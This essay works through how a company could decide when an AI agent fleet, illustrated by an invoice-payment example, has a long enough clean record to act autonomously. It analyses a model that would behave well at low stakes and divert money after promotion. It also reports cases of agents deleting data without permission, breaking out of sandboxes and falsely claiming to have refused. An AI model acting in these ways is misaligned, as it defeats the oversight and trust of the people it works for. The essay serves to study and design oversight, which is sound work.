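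By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. A company that searches its logs for suspicious remarks measures only whether the model says it is being tested, but the company needs to know whether the model acts differently as a result.

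The company has probably told the invoice fleet in its instructions that a person will release each payment. If so, every invoice in the fleet's record comes from supervised work, and promotion would move the fleet to a context it has never been in. The company can reduce the difference by putting the approval step in the payment system, where the agent can't see it, and leaving the instructions unchanged when it promotes the fleet. Conditions before and after promotion would then at least look the same to the agent.

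### When many copies help

Clustering doesn't always matter much. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, rarely receives the same prompt twice. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that accounting for repeated prompts barely changed the margin of error. If the fleet's invoices were as varied as those prompts and didn't share some less obvious cause of failure, its raw count would be much closer to its effective sample size.

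Random variation in a model's output also makes repeated cases partly independent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates differences between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. An erratic agent has a lower r than a consistent one with the same failure rate, so each invoice in its record is better evidence of that rate. Still, repetition reduces uncertainty only up to a point. In an example by Miller, where questions vary evenly in difficulty, running each question many times removes at most two-thirds of the uncertainty in a model's average score. The rest comes from the choice of questions, so reducing it requires new ones.

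Shared weights also have an advantage. A flaw in one copy of the agent is probably in all of them, so the company can find it once and correct it everywhere. If the company hired 200 clerks instead, finding one clerk's bad habits would reveal little about the other 199. The fleet will also run into a flaw sooner. It processes 100,000 invoices in 17 hours, work that would take a clerk ten years, so a flaw that affects one invoice in 100,000 should appear on the fleet's first day.

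Somebody still has to notice the flaw. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, yet OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In a week, the invoice fleet would process another million invoices with the same flaw.

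## Consequential decisions: counting only what could do harm

Few of the fleet's two million invoices could have led to serious harm, however many suppliers they came from. Before the company gives the fleet power over money, it mainly needs to know how the fleet behaves when a mistake would be expensive. It could therefore count only consequential decisions in the fleet's record.

An incident in February 2026 shows that good behavior on easy tasks can be a poor guide to behavior on consequential ones. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an AI agent to her real email account and told it to suggest deletions but not to act without permission. The same set-up had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but on the real one it started deleting mail and continued after Yue told it to stop. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) suggests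 that the real inbox was so much larger that Yue's original instruction dropped out of the model's working memory.

In April, a coding agent was doing a routine job for PocketOS, a car-rental platform, in a staging environment (a copy of a system used to test changes). When a credential didn't work, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted a storage volume. This wiped out the company's live database and its backups, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026). A list of consequential tasks would not have included that job, so a company has to look for consequential decisions among an agent's individual actions.

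### How often agents do something irreversible

Besides Claude Code, Anthropic studied its public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, only 0.8% (about 8,000) appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering.

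Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Where they could check, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Claude also couldn't distinguish real actions from tests, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security evaluations.

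Anthropic couldn't link API calls into sessions, so it had to judge each action separately, which can hide harm that builds up over several steps. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a rule that takes the session into account. Once an agent has read data, the rule treats any later call that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded test runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. Their rule flagged all 29, while a simpler rule that flagged every change to data caught 18. Catching the other 11 required treating web requests as possible leaks, because a web request looks like reading but can carry private data out.

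An irreversible action also isn't always harmful. Nobody can unsend a polite email to a customer, but that rarely matters. Conversely, a clerk can correct a supplier's bank details in seconds, but money already sent to the wrong account may be gone. Waghmare and Sufi keep reversibility separate from severity for this reason. The 0.8% includes many trivial actions and leaves out some dangerous ones, so it is only a rough guide to the share of consequential decisions.

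### From actions to consequential decisions

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate for irreversible actions is at most one in 1,000, the company needs 3,000 of them without a failure. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, that takes 375,000 actions. If each invoice counts as one action, the fleet reaches that total in 2.6 days and the clerk in about 37 years. If each invoice takes five tool calls and each call counts as an action, the fleet needs about half a day.

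Within that limit, the fleet could still get more than one irreversible action wrong every day, because it would perform 1,152 of them daily. A limit of one in 100,000 would take 260 days to establish.

Counting this way makes checking much easier. The supervisor can read about 1,440 invoices a day if someone covers the role around the clock. If they pick invoices at random, they see 11 or 12 irreversible actions a day and need 260 days to check 3,000. If the system sends them the irreversible ones first, they can check all 1,152 each day and still have time for a few hundred others. They may still miss a forged invoice that looks genuine, so some detection lag remains.

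The company should measure its own share instead of using Anthropic's. Programmers can usually reverse an edit to code, and sampling by tool call gives extra weight to jobs with many small edits. If only one invoice in 1,000 involved a first payment to a new bank account, the fleet would handle 144 such invoices a day and need three weeks to reach 3,000.

The share will probably change over time too. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% of use (estimated from downloads) in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but Stein also found rapid growth in tools for financial transactions.

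### Why a harmful agent might behave well at first

An agent might also behave well because the stakes are low. Suppose the fleet runs on a model that would divert a payment to an outside account if it expected to gain by doing so, and the company removes the model as soon as it diverts one. The model can divert $100 during the trial and $10,000 after promotion. Let δ be the chance that a well-behaved model gets promoted before the company replaces it for some other reason.

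- Diverting money now is worth $100.
- Waiting is worth δ × $10,000.

Waiting is better whenever δ is above 1%. The model then produces the same clean record as an honest one, so the company can't use the record to tell them apart. If the company initially thought there was a 1% chance that it had such a model, it should still think so after 5,000 or five million clean invoices.

Economists have studied this problem in people for decades. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a partner whose motives are uncertain. The partner can show that they are reliable only through their actions, so they benefit from building a good reputation, and in some situations they then benefit from exploiting the trust it earned them.

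Some online sellers seem to have built up their ratings with trivial sales before offering expensive items. *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007) reports that Jennifer Brown and John Morgan studied eBay listings in 2005 that appeared to exist only to raise the seller's feedback rating. One seller posted 304 such offers, mostly for a penny, and lost $87.64 on them overall. After reaching a rating of 598, the seller offered plots of land with opening bids of $2,200 to $6,000, and received no positive feedback on the land sales. That doesn't prove fraud, but positive feedback from penny sales was poor evidence of how the seller would handle a land sale.

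Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, call this weakness "value imbalance". It affects any rating system that gives a small sale the same weight as a large one. In simulated markets, they defeated several proposed reputation systems using only well-chosen sequences of honest and dishonest sales. The cheating sellers didn't need to know which system the market used.

The usual remedy is to start small and raise the stakes gradually. In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, two partners who are unsure of each other generally do best this way, and it soon becomes clear which partners are good and which are bad. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, this is because a partner with nothing to gain from long-term cooperation may cheat early, while little is at stake.

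Whether this works on the invoice model depends on how much it gives up by behaving well. Suppose each promotion multiplies the amount it can divert by k, and δ is now its chance of reaching the next step. It diverts money immediately only if k is less than 1/δ. With δ = 0.9, each step can raise the limit by at most 11%, so going from $100 to $10,000 takes 44 steps. But the model then has only a 1% chance of surviving all 44. If the risk is that the company switches models, an honest model faces the same odds, so the company would almost never get one to the $10,000 limit.

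If behaving well at each step costs the model a quarter of what it could have diverted, the stakes can rise by up to (1 + 0.25)/0.9, or 39% a step. At that rate, the increase takes 15 steps, and a model has about a one in five chance of surviving them. A dishonest supplier bears such a cost, because filling an order properly takes money and effort. It is hard to see what a model loses by processing an invoice correctly, so the economists' remedy may work less well on models than on people.

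### What the argument assumes

None of this applies unless the model has an aim that diverted money or wider permissions would serve, and keeps that aim throughout the trial. The copy that behaves well today usually won't be the copy that gains after promotion, so each copy must care about what other copies will be able to do. It must also know that promotion depends on its record, and recognise which decisions are too small to be worth the risk.

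A model that behaves well only until it is promoted has to keep up the pretence in every copy. If it slipped once in 100,000 invoices, the fleet would slip about 20 times in a fortnight. A large number of low-stakes invoices can therefore expose such a model if it is careless and someone notices the slips.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated to pursue a goal over several hours, which is very different from hiding an aim through weeks of ordinary work. But a company can't rule out a patient, harmful model from its low-stakes record, because such a model would behave well when the stakes were low.

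If the assumptions fail, a small job becomes much better evidence about a large one. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, describe firms that place a trial order to learn whether a new supplier can carry out a big project. A supplier that isn't hiding anything will show many of its weaknesses on the trial order. Similarly, a fleet that misreads bank details on $50 invoices will probably misread them on $50,000 invoices.

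But an agent with no hidden aim can still fail when the stakes rise, and nothing in the account of Yue's inbox suggests a plan. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents took irreversible actions that affected users without recognising that they had gone beyond their competence. On a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, it places their actions at level 4 but their understanding at level 2, below the point at which an agent can tell when to hand over to a person. Large payments may bring difficulties that small ones lack, so the company needs some consequential decisions in the record even if it dismisses the strategic argument.

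### Early stages rule out the decisions that count

Counting only the consequential decisions an agent makes alone creates a problem for staged autonomy, because the early stages exist to keep an untested agent away from dangerous decisions. Under the Agentic Trust Framework, an agent makes no consequential decision alone during its six or more weeks as an Intern and a Junior. The invoice fleet has prepared millions of payments but released none, so by this count it has no record and can't build one until the company promotes it.

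One answer is to count the agent's proposals. When the fleet prepares a first payment to a new bank account, it has already made the judgement that matters, even though a person releases the money. A supervisor who works through 1,152 such proposals a day could finish the 3,000 in under three days.

However, the count is only as reliable as the reviews. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of API calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones. The company suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. People may therefore review a smaller share of the work as it becomes harder.

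A record of proposals also leaves out anything the agent does without proposing it, as when the PocketOS agent deleted the volume without asking. According to SmarterArticles, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found in October 2026 that agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. A model awaiting promotion also has a strong incentive to make good proposals while a person is checking them.

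The invoice company could instead plant test cases among the real work, such as a forged request to change a supplier's bank details, and set the payment system to block any resulting payments. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests agents on tasks where the right move is not to act. Some agents took the irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. The tests caught this by checking the log of tool calls as well as the agent's final answer, and the company would need to check both too.

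The fleet could process 3,000 planted cases in half an hour, but the cases wouldn't be independent if the testers wrote 20 scenarios and made 150 variations of each. With a correlation of 0.05 within each scenario, they would provide only as much information as about 355 independent cases, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from one in 1,000 to about one in 120. The agent may also recognise that it is being tested. And the testers can plant only the dangers they have thought of, which probably wouldn't have included a stray access token in an unrelated file.

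The remaining option is to let the agent make real decisions with small stakes and raise the stakes in steps. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction*, a theoretical and experimental study, found that the person delegating the work earned more when stakes started small than when they stayed equal throughout. For the fleet, the company might begin with payments under $100. The fleet would pay real suppliers without a supervisor in between, so the record would then include decisions it made alone.

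But a limit on each payment doesn't keep the total small. At 144,000 payments a day, a $100 limit would let the fleet send up to $14.4 million daily. Kerr and Cohen describe a related weakness, "reputation lag", in which a seller can cheat almost without limit before the first complaints arrive. The company would need to cap the fleet's total spending as well.

If the company waited 60 days at each of the 15 steps calculated above to give failures time to surface, the fleet would need about two and a half years to reach $10,000. Larger steps would be quicker, but they would give a patient model more to gain by waiting. Some decisions also can't be tested at a smaller scale, such as deleting a database or disclosing a client's bank details.

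### A threshold or a scale

The company must then decide how much each consequential decision counts. The simplest method is a threshold, where every payment above $10,000 counts once and smaller payments don't count. Alternatively, it could weight each decision by how much the company could lose.

Suppose the fleet is now releasing payments and has gone two weeks without a failure in any of three groups. If failures are independent and the company would have noticed every one, the limits are as follows.

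| Kind of payment | Clean payments | 95% limit on the failure rate | Loss per failure | Limit on expected loss, next fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat payment to a known account | 2,000,000 | 1 in 668,000 | $500 | $1,500 |
| First payment to a new account | 16,000 | 1 in 5,300 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Payment of $1 million | 100 | 1 in 34 | $1 million | $3 million |

After n payments without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the next fortnight brings another n payments of the same kind, the limit on the expected number of failures is about three for every row, because n cancels out. The possible loss therefore depends almost entirely on the cost of one failure, and two million clean repeat payments do not reduce the $3 million in the bottom row.

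A $10,000 threshold would combine the last two groups into 16,100 clean decisions, with a limit of about one in 5,400. The combined figure would hide that only 100 of those decisions involved the largest payments. A threshold also encourages people to split one large payment into several smaller ones.

Weighting by loss has a different fault if the company adds everything into one score. The repeat payments put $1 billion at risk in total and the million-dollar payments $100 million, so the fleet would earn ten times as much credit for the easy work.

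Kerr and Cohen found a similar flaw in a scheme of their own, in which a seller needs more units of trust to make a larger sale, so a new seller can't jump straight to an expensive one. The market holds the units until the buyer reports back, then returns them with a few more if the seller was honest and keeps them if the seller cheated. But a seller who keeps making sales of the same size builds up "surplus trust" and can use it to cheat without harming the rest of the business. A fleet with 144,000 invoices a day would build up a surplus very quickly.

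Keeping a separate count for each size of loss avoids both faults. Small payments made without error then don't count towards the record for large ones, and the company can still multiply each failure rate by the loss to see which payments are riskiest. But the largest payments are rare, so their count will stay low for a long time.

### Who decides what counts

Someone still has to classify each action, and careful people disagree about how. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility, with help from AI. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI help, the new ratings matched the original ones for only 75 of 148 tools. Most of the changes were to less reversible classes. The original ratings put 34 of the 150 sampled tools in the least reversible class, and the review put 65 there. If a company counted only actions in that class, switching to the reviewed ratings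 could nearly double the agent's record without the agent doing anything more. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count the chance that an outsider sees a change before anyone reverses it.

Tool makers often supply their own labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their five classes, and the resulting class differed from the one in their draft for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 tools, using the maker's label would have removed an approval step that the draft required. The standard that defines these labels warns against relying on them unless the source is trustworthy.

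Stein rates a tool's stakes using an American database of occupations, which scores the impact of decisions in each job from 0 to 100. A tool is high-stakes if it supports occupations that score above 75. This method gives consistent ratings for thousands of tools and prevents anyone with an interest in a particular agent from choosing the ratings. But the ratings reflect the occupation more than the action. A tool for grading students in bulk is rated low-stakes, even though a grade could determine whether a student graduates.

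*POLAR* (2026), a system that blocks an agent's calls when it can't find an acceptable way to undo them, relies on labels that people write by hand. Others can therefore inspect the assumptions behind the labels, although according to the paper this doesn't make them correct. Hand-written labels are probably best for the invoice company, since it has only a few kinds of payment to label. The people who would bear the loss, such as its clients' finance managers, should have a say in the labels.

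During the trial, the team that runs the fleet wants many actions to count as consequential because that makes the record longer, but after promotion it wants few to count because each one may need approval. The company can balance these incentives by using the same list of consequential actions for the trial record and for later approvals. If the team labels routine payments as consequential to lengthen the record, it will have to keep seeking approval for them after promotion.

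## Combining the units in a promotion rule

A promotion rule can set a minimum in each of several units, so that a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. The US rule for intermittent federal staff requires both 260 days of work and a full year of elapsed time. If the invoice company instead combined the units into one score, its fleet could make up for not having worked through a quarter-end by processing another million easy invoices.

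Several minimums take less time to meet together than one after another, because most of them run at the same time. A day's work counts toward both the invoice minimum and the calendar minimum. The trial therefore lasts as long as its slowest requirement, and speeding up the others doesn't shorten it.

### Thirty days and 500 edits on Wikipedia

An account on the English-language Wikipedia becomes "extended confirmed" once it is 30 days old and has made 500 edits. Its owner can then edit articles on some of the most disputed subjects, such as the Arab–Israeli conflict. The waiting period delays people who register to join a current dispute, while people who registered years ago and never contributed still have to make the 500 edits.

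Neither minimum measures quality. Moving a comma counts as much as writing a page of an article, and even vandalism adds to the edit count. Some editors pad their count with hundreds of trivial changes, then go straight to the disputed article. Wikipedia's guidelines treat this as gaming the system, and administrators can take the status away. Padding takes a person a few hours, but a script could do it in minutes, which would leave the 30-day minimum as the only real obstacle.

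### Permits and practice hours for learner drivers

California makes a driver under 18 hold a learner's permit for at least six months and complete 50 hours of supervised practice, ten of them at night. The night hours are a minimum for one context, and the state's rules for self-driving trucks include a similar minimum. Of the million test miles a truck needs before commercial deployment, 200,000 must be in California, according to Covington.

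It isn't clear whether a longer permit period or more practice hours makes teenage drivers safer. *Graduated Licensing Laws and Fatal Crashes of Teenage Drivers* (McCartt and colleagues, 2010) compared American states and found no link between either requirement and fatal crash rates, after allowing for the other parts of each state's law. It did find fewer fatal crashes among teenagers who had to wait until they were older for a licence. However, Masten, Foss and Marshall (2013) linked permit periods of nine to 12 months to fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds. Parents usually vouch for the practice hours, so a family can exaggerate them more easily than it can falsify the date on a permit.

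Even a clear answer for teenage drivers might not apply to the fleet of agents. Learners improve with practice and mature while they wait, so either requirement could prevent crashes without screening anyone out. A model with fixed weights does not get better at invoices by processing more of them. It might improve if the company retrained it on its own record, but the record from before the retraining would then describe a different agent. For a fixed model, a minimum time or number of actions can only provide evidence and give people time to prepare.

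### Bake time at Amazon

Software releases are a closer precedent, because a program doesn't improve with practice either. A company can install a new version on a few machines, watch it, and then continue in larger waves. *New Amazon Builders' Library Article* (AWS, 2020) introduced AWS engineer Clare Liguori's account of how Amazon does this. Between waves, Amazon lets the new version "bake" until enough time has passed and enough requests have arrived. Graphite, which makes code review tools, quotes an example of the second condition: "wait for at least 100 requests to the Create API".

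A hundred clean requests put an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, which is enough to catch a plainly broken version. The condition also specifies the kind of request, because a new version might answer a million read requests before anyone used it to create something, just as the fleet might process thousands of invoices before it encountered a new bank account.

Brooker (2022), who also works at AWS, points out that waiting helps only if problems appear soon enough after a release to be caught during the wait, and if somebody is looking for them.

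Amazon waits longer after the early waves than after the later ones, which makes sense for faults that appear within hours. If a wrong payment takes 60 days to surface, shorter later waits would expose more and more money to a fault that nobody has had time to find.

### The invoice trial

Suppose the company wants the fleet to release payments itself, including irreversible ones such as a first payment to a new bank account. To limit the failure rate for irreversible payments to one in 1,000, it needs 3,000 of them without a failure. It also wants people to review all 3,000, and it wants the trial to include a quarter-end and leave time for late errors to surface.

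| Requirement | Time needed with 200 copies |
|---|---|
| 3,000 invoices of any kind | 30 minutes |
| 3,000 irreversible actions, at 0.8% of invoices | 2.6 days |
| Human review of 3,000 irreversible actions | 21 working days (about 29 calendar days) |
| A quarter-end and time for late errors | about 90 days |

The review takes longer than the supervisor's one-minute checks because a reviewer has to find the purchase order and confirm, from a source other than the invoice, that the new account belongs to the supplier. At five minutes each, 3,000 cases take 250 hours. Two reviewers, each spending six hours a day on this, review 144 cases a day.

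The company could start the 90 days on 24 September, count the fortnight to 7 October, which includes the end of a quarter, and then watch for failures until 22 December. With a mean detection lag of 60 days, about 75% of the fortnight's failures would have surfaced by then. If the company missed that quarter-end, the 90 days could not usefully begin until the next one, almost three months later.

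The fleet performs about 16,000 irreversible actions in the two weeks. The reviewers draw 3,000 of them at random and finish checking them in late October. The company still needs the remaining two months to catch forgeries that both the fleet and the reviewers missed.

### When another limit takes over

The calendar requirement determines the length of this trial because the fleet is large and the company asks for only 3,000 reviews. In other circumstances, a different requirement takes the longest to meet.

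| Situation | Producing the cases | Reviewing them | Calendar and follow-up | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 copies, 3,000 cases | 2.6 days | 29 days | 90 days | Calendar |
| Two copies, 3,000 cases | 260 days | 29 days | 90 days | Production |
| 200 copies, 3,000 payments of $1 million | 420 days | 29 days | 90 days | Production |
| 200 copies, 30,000 cases | 26 days | 292 days | 90 days | Review |
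| 200 copies, 30,000 cases, automated review | 26 days | 1 day | 90 days | Calendar |
| 200 copies, 3,000 cases, mean lag of one week | 2.6 days | 29 days | 28 days | Review |

With only two copies, the company waits most of a year for enough irreversible payments. The full fleet takes just as long to make enough million-dollar payments, because it handles only about 100 in a fortnight. More reviewers wouldn't help in either case. The company would have to accept a looser limit or find other evidence, such as planted test cases.

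The 30,000 cases would lower the limit on the failure rate to one in 10,000. With that many cases, automation saves about 200 days, but it would save none in the original trial. The last row assumes that suppliers confirm each payment, which cuts the mean lag to a week. Two weeks of counting and two of follow-up would then reveal 94% of the failures, a larger share than in the 90-day trial.

Automated review can cover a great deal of material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The invoice company's two reviewers would need about 256 years to review the same 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each.

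But an automated reviewer that runs on the same model as the fleet may make the same mistakes, as the Hanabi experiments suggest. The company can test the reviewer with planted errors. If the reviewer catches 300 out of 300, it probably misses no more than 1% of errors like those, and a case it passes is nearly as good as one a person has read. It could still miss a kind of error that nobody thought to plant.

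### What earns credit

The fleet processes two million invoices in the counted fortnight, but the rule counts only the 3,000 that people reviewed. This removes the reason to pad the record, because another million easy invoices would add nothing to the count and the reviewed cases come from the irreversible ones. Someone outside the team that runs the fleet should select those cases, or the team could steer the reviewers towards familiar suppliers.

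The reviewers' own attention matters too, so the planted checks that Weber and Taneja recommend belong in this trial as well.

The company should also apply the record only to the contexts in which the fleet earned it. Suppose 1,800 of the 3,000 cases came from a retailer, 1,190 from a builder and ten from a hospital. Taken separately, these cases support an upper limit of one in 600 for the retailer, one in 400 for the builder and 26% for the hospital. If the company looked only at the pooled limit of one in 1,000, it would overlook how little it knows about the hospital's payments. It could promote the fleet for the other two clients and keep approving the hospital's payments by hand.

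Keeping a separate record for each of the three clients, with a limit of one in 1,000 for each, would take 9,000 reviews, or about three months of work for the two reviewers. Pooling the records avoids this, but the company then needs a reason to believe that the fleet fails at similar rates for all three clients. The effective sample size may also be well below 3,000 if many cases share a cause of failure. In what follows, I assume that the company has a good reason to pool its clients and that clustering is slight.

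### Capping the daily volume

Suppose that by 22 December the reviewers have found no failures and no one has complained about the fortnight's irreversible payments. The company can then be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But at full volume the fleet would release 1,152 irreversible payments a day, and each failure would go unnoticed for 60 days on average.

The number of undiscovered failures at any moment settles at

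failure rate × payments per day × mean lag in days

This is a case of Little's law, which relates the number of people in a queue to how fast they arrive and how long they stay. At the upper limit on the failure rate, full volume would leave about 69 wrong payments undiscovered at any given time. If each cost $20,000, the company would have nearly $1.4 million in losses it didn't know about.

The company can rearrange this calculation to find a cap. If it could survive $100,000 of hidden losses, or five failures, it should allow at most 5 / (0.001 × 60), or about 83, irreversible payments a day. So on 22 December it decides to let the fleet release 83 a day on its own, while people keep releasing the other 1,069. The company can set a separate cap for repeat payments to known accounts, where each mistake costs much less.

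A cap also limits the damage an agent can do between an alarm and a halt. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. In that time, the invoice fleet would process 15,000 invoices at full speed but release only about nine irreversible payments under the cap.

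OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The invoice company could build something similar, but it would help only with failures that someone notices quickly, while a cap works even when nobody has noticed a failure.

### Raising the cap in steps

The cap can rise as the record grows. In the 60 days after promotion, the fleet releases about 5,000 irreversible payments, and the two reviewers have time to check all of them. If they find no failure, the clean record reaches almost 8,000 payments, the limit on the failure rate falls to about one in 2,660, and the cap rises to 222 a day.

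From then on, the fleet releases more than the reviewers can read. The reviewers add about 6,200 cases every 60 days, so each further step raises the cap by about 171. The fleet would reach its full volume at the seventh step, about 14 months after promotion.

If getting suppliers to confirm payments cut the mean lag from 60 days to one week, the opening cap would be 714 a day. The company could also take a step every week, so the fleet would reach full volume in three weeks. This would save over a year, far more than hiring a third reviewer would.

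These steps raise only the number of payments. The company also needs a limit on the size of each payment to guard against a model that waits for a larger sum, and it should raise that limit separately.

### When the count starts again

A rule that allows no failures will reject many fleets that are good enough. A fleet that gets one irreversible payment in 2,500 wrong is well within the limit of one in 1,000, but it has only a 30% chance of getting through 3,000 such payments without a failure.

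After one failure, the company could extend the trial instead of ending it. It would need about 4,750 cases with no further failure to support the same limit, which means another 12 working days of review. The company should write this option into the rule before the trial starts and require somewhat more cases, because every extension gives a bad fleet another chance to pass.

Restarting the count from zero is less strict than it sounds, because a company that keeps restarting will eventually get a clean run by luck. A fleet with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would take about 19,000 cases on average to produce 3,000 clean ones in a row. The two reviewers would check that many in about six months. The company should therefore carry old failures into the new count unless it has found and fixed the cause.

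A fix usually changes the agent, perhaps through new instructions or a new tool, so part of its old record no longer applies. California's rules on modified self-driving cars work the same way, and Covington advises manufacturers that they may need to allow for the extra time when planning technical changes.

Switching to a new model is the largest change, and passing the old tests doesn't make up for the new model's lack of a record. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the long-running model OpenAI paused had failed in ways the existing tests missed. The invoice company should expect a new model to fail in ways its planted cases don't cover.

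When the model changes, though, the company can still use its list of consequential actions and its estimate of the detection lag, which depends mostly on how suppliers and clients behave. It also doesn't need to retrain its reviewers.

The company can also run the new model on the same invoices as the old one, without letting it pay anything, and compare their decisions. If they disagree on 80 of the fortnight's 16,000 irreversible payments, the reviewers can read all 80 in a day. If the new model's decision was right, or at least harmless, each time, the company has some reason to carry over part of the old record. The comparison can't reveal errors that both models make, and it covers only the kinds of invoice that arrived in that fortnight.

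### The case against deciding by count

Some developers base promotion on a review instead of a count of days or actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the handling of the company's models into research, staff use and public release. A model moves to the next stage after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, the decision depends on the reviewers' conclusions, with no set number of tasks or days.

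At OpenAI, a model's track record still matters, but people have to interpret it. Before staff can use a model outside its isolated environment, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave. Before a public release, it looks again at the monitoring alerts raised while staff used the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists many sources for a risk assessment, including tests, outside research, incident investigations, monitoring after release and experience with other deployed models.

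The fullest form of such a review is a safety case, like the ones California requires for self-driving cars. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) contributes to a newer debate about safety cases for frontier AI. A safety case can include things that a count leaves out, such as a payment system that blocks transfers to unconfirmed accounts. A count with no errors looks the same whether the fleet can't make a mistake or just hasn't made one yet. A safety case can also address rare dangers that no feasible trial would reveal.

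A good safety case is hard to write for an AI model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as a long-term goal. It says they probably cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

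A judgement is also easier to change under pressure than a number. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to revise a risk threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but would rather they kept to it, since people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why a threshold shouldn't apply. To counter this pressure, OpenAI's guidelines require several senior managers to review each safety case and let any of them veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The guidelines would also make the managers who run the training answerable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

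The invoice company can use both a count and a review. It can hold the review only after the fleet has met every minimum, and still let the reviewers say no. The minimums keep a persuasive team from winning promotion with too little evidence, and the reviewers can object to a long record that is missing something important.

### Months of internal use as evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a track record as one part of a larger argument. It assesses whether the company's models, as of 15 July, might cause a catastrophe by deliberately undermining an organisation they work in, and concludes that the risk is low. One of its claims is that experience with earlier models makes severe misalignment unlikely in the current ones, at least the kind that affects their behaviour in many situations.

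This experience counts in the models' favour only if Anthropic would have noticed misconduct. The report argues, in Mowshowitz's summary, that succeeding even once would take a model so much planning that monitoring would catch it at some point. The arithmetic resembles the zero-failure bound. If monitoring had an independent 10% chance of catching each of 30 attempts, all 30 would go undetected only about 4% of the time. But the chances may not be independent, because a single gap in the monitoring could hide all 30.

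Anthropic has had such a gap in its cybersecurity evaluations. In about 141,000 runs, Claude could have reached the internet when it was supposed to be isolated, and in three incidents it broke into real systems. Mowshowitz considers well-monitored pilot use by staff valuable evidence, but objects that Anthropic didn't notice these incidents until it searched its old records after the events at OpenAI.

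That search also missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. The incidents happened during evaluations, which Anthropic may monitor differently from its staff's everyday use of Claude. Even so, a trial that ended in June would have counted the January run as clean. The later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, which is much better evidence than the earlier absence of reports.

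In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument using only the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If a model's record is clean because its abilities are limited, even years of that record would give little reason to trust a more capable model.
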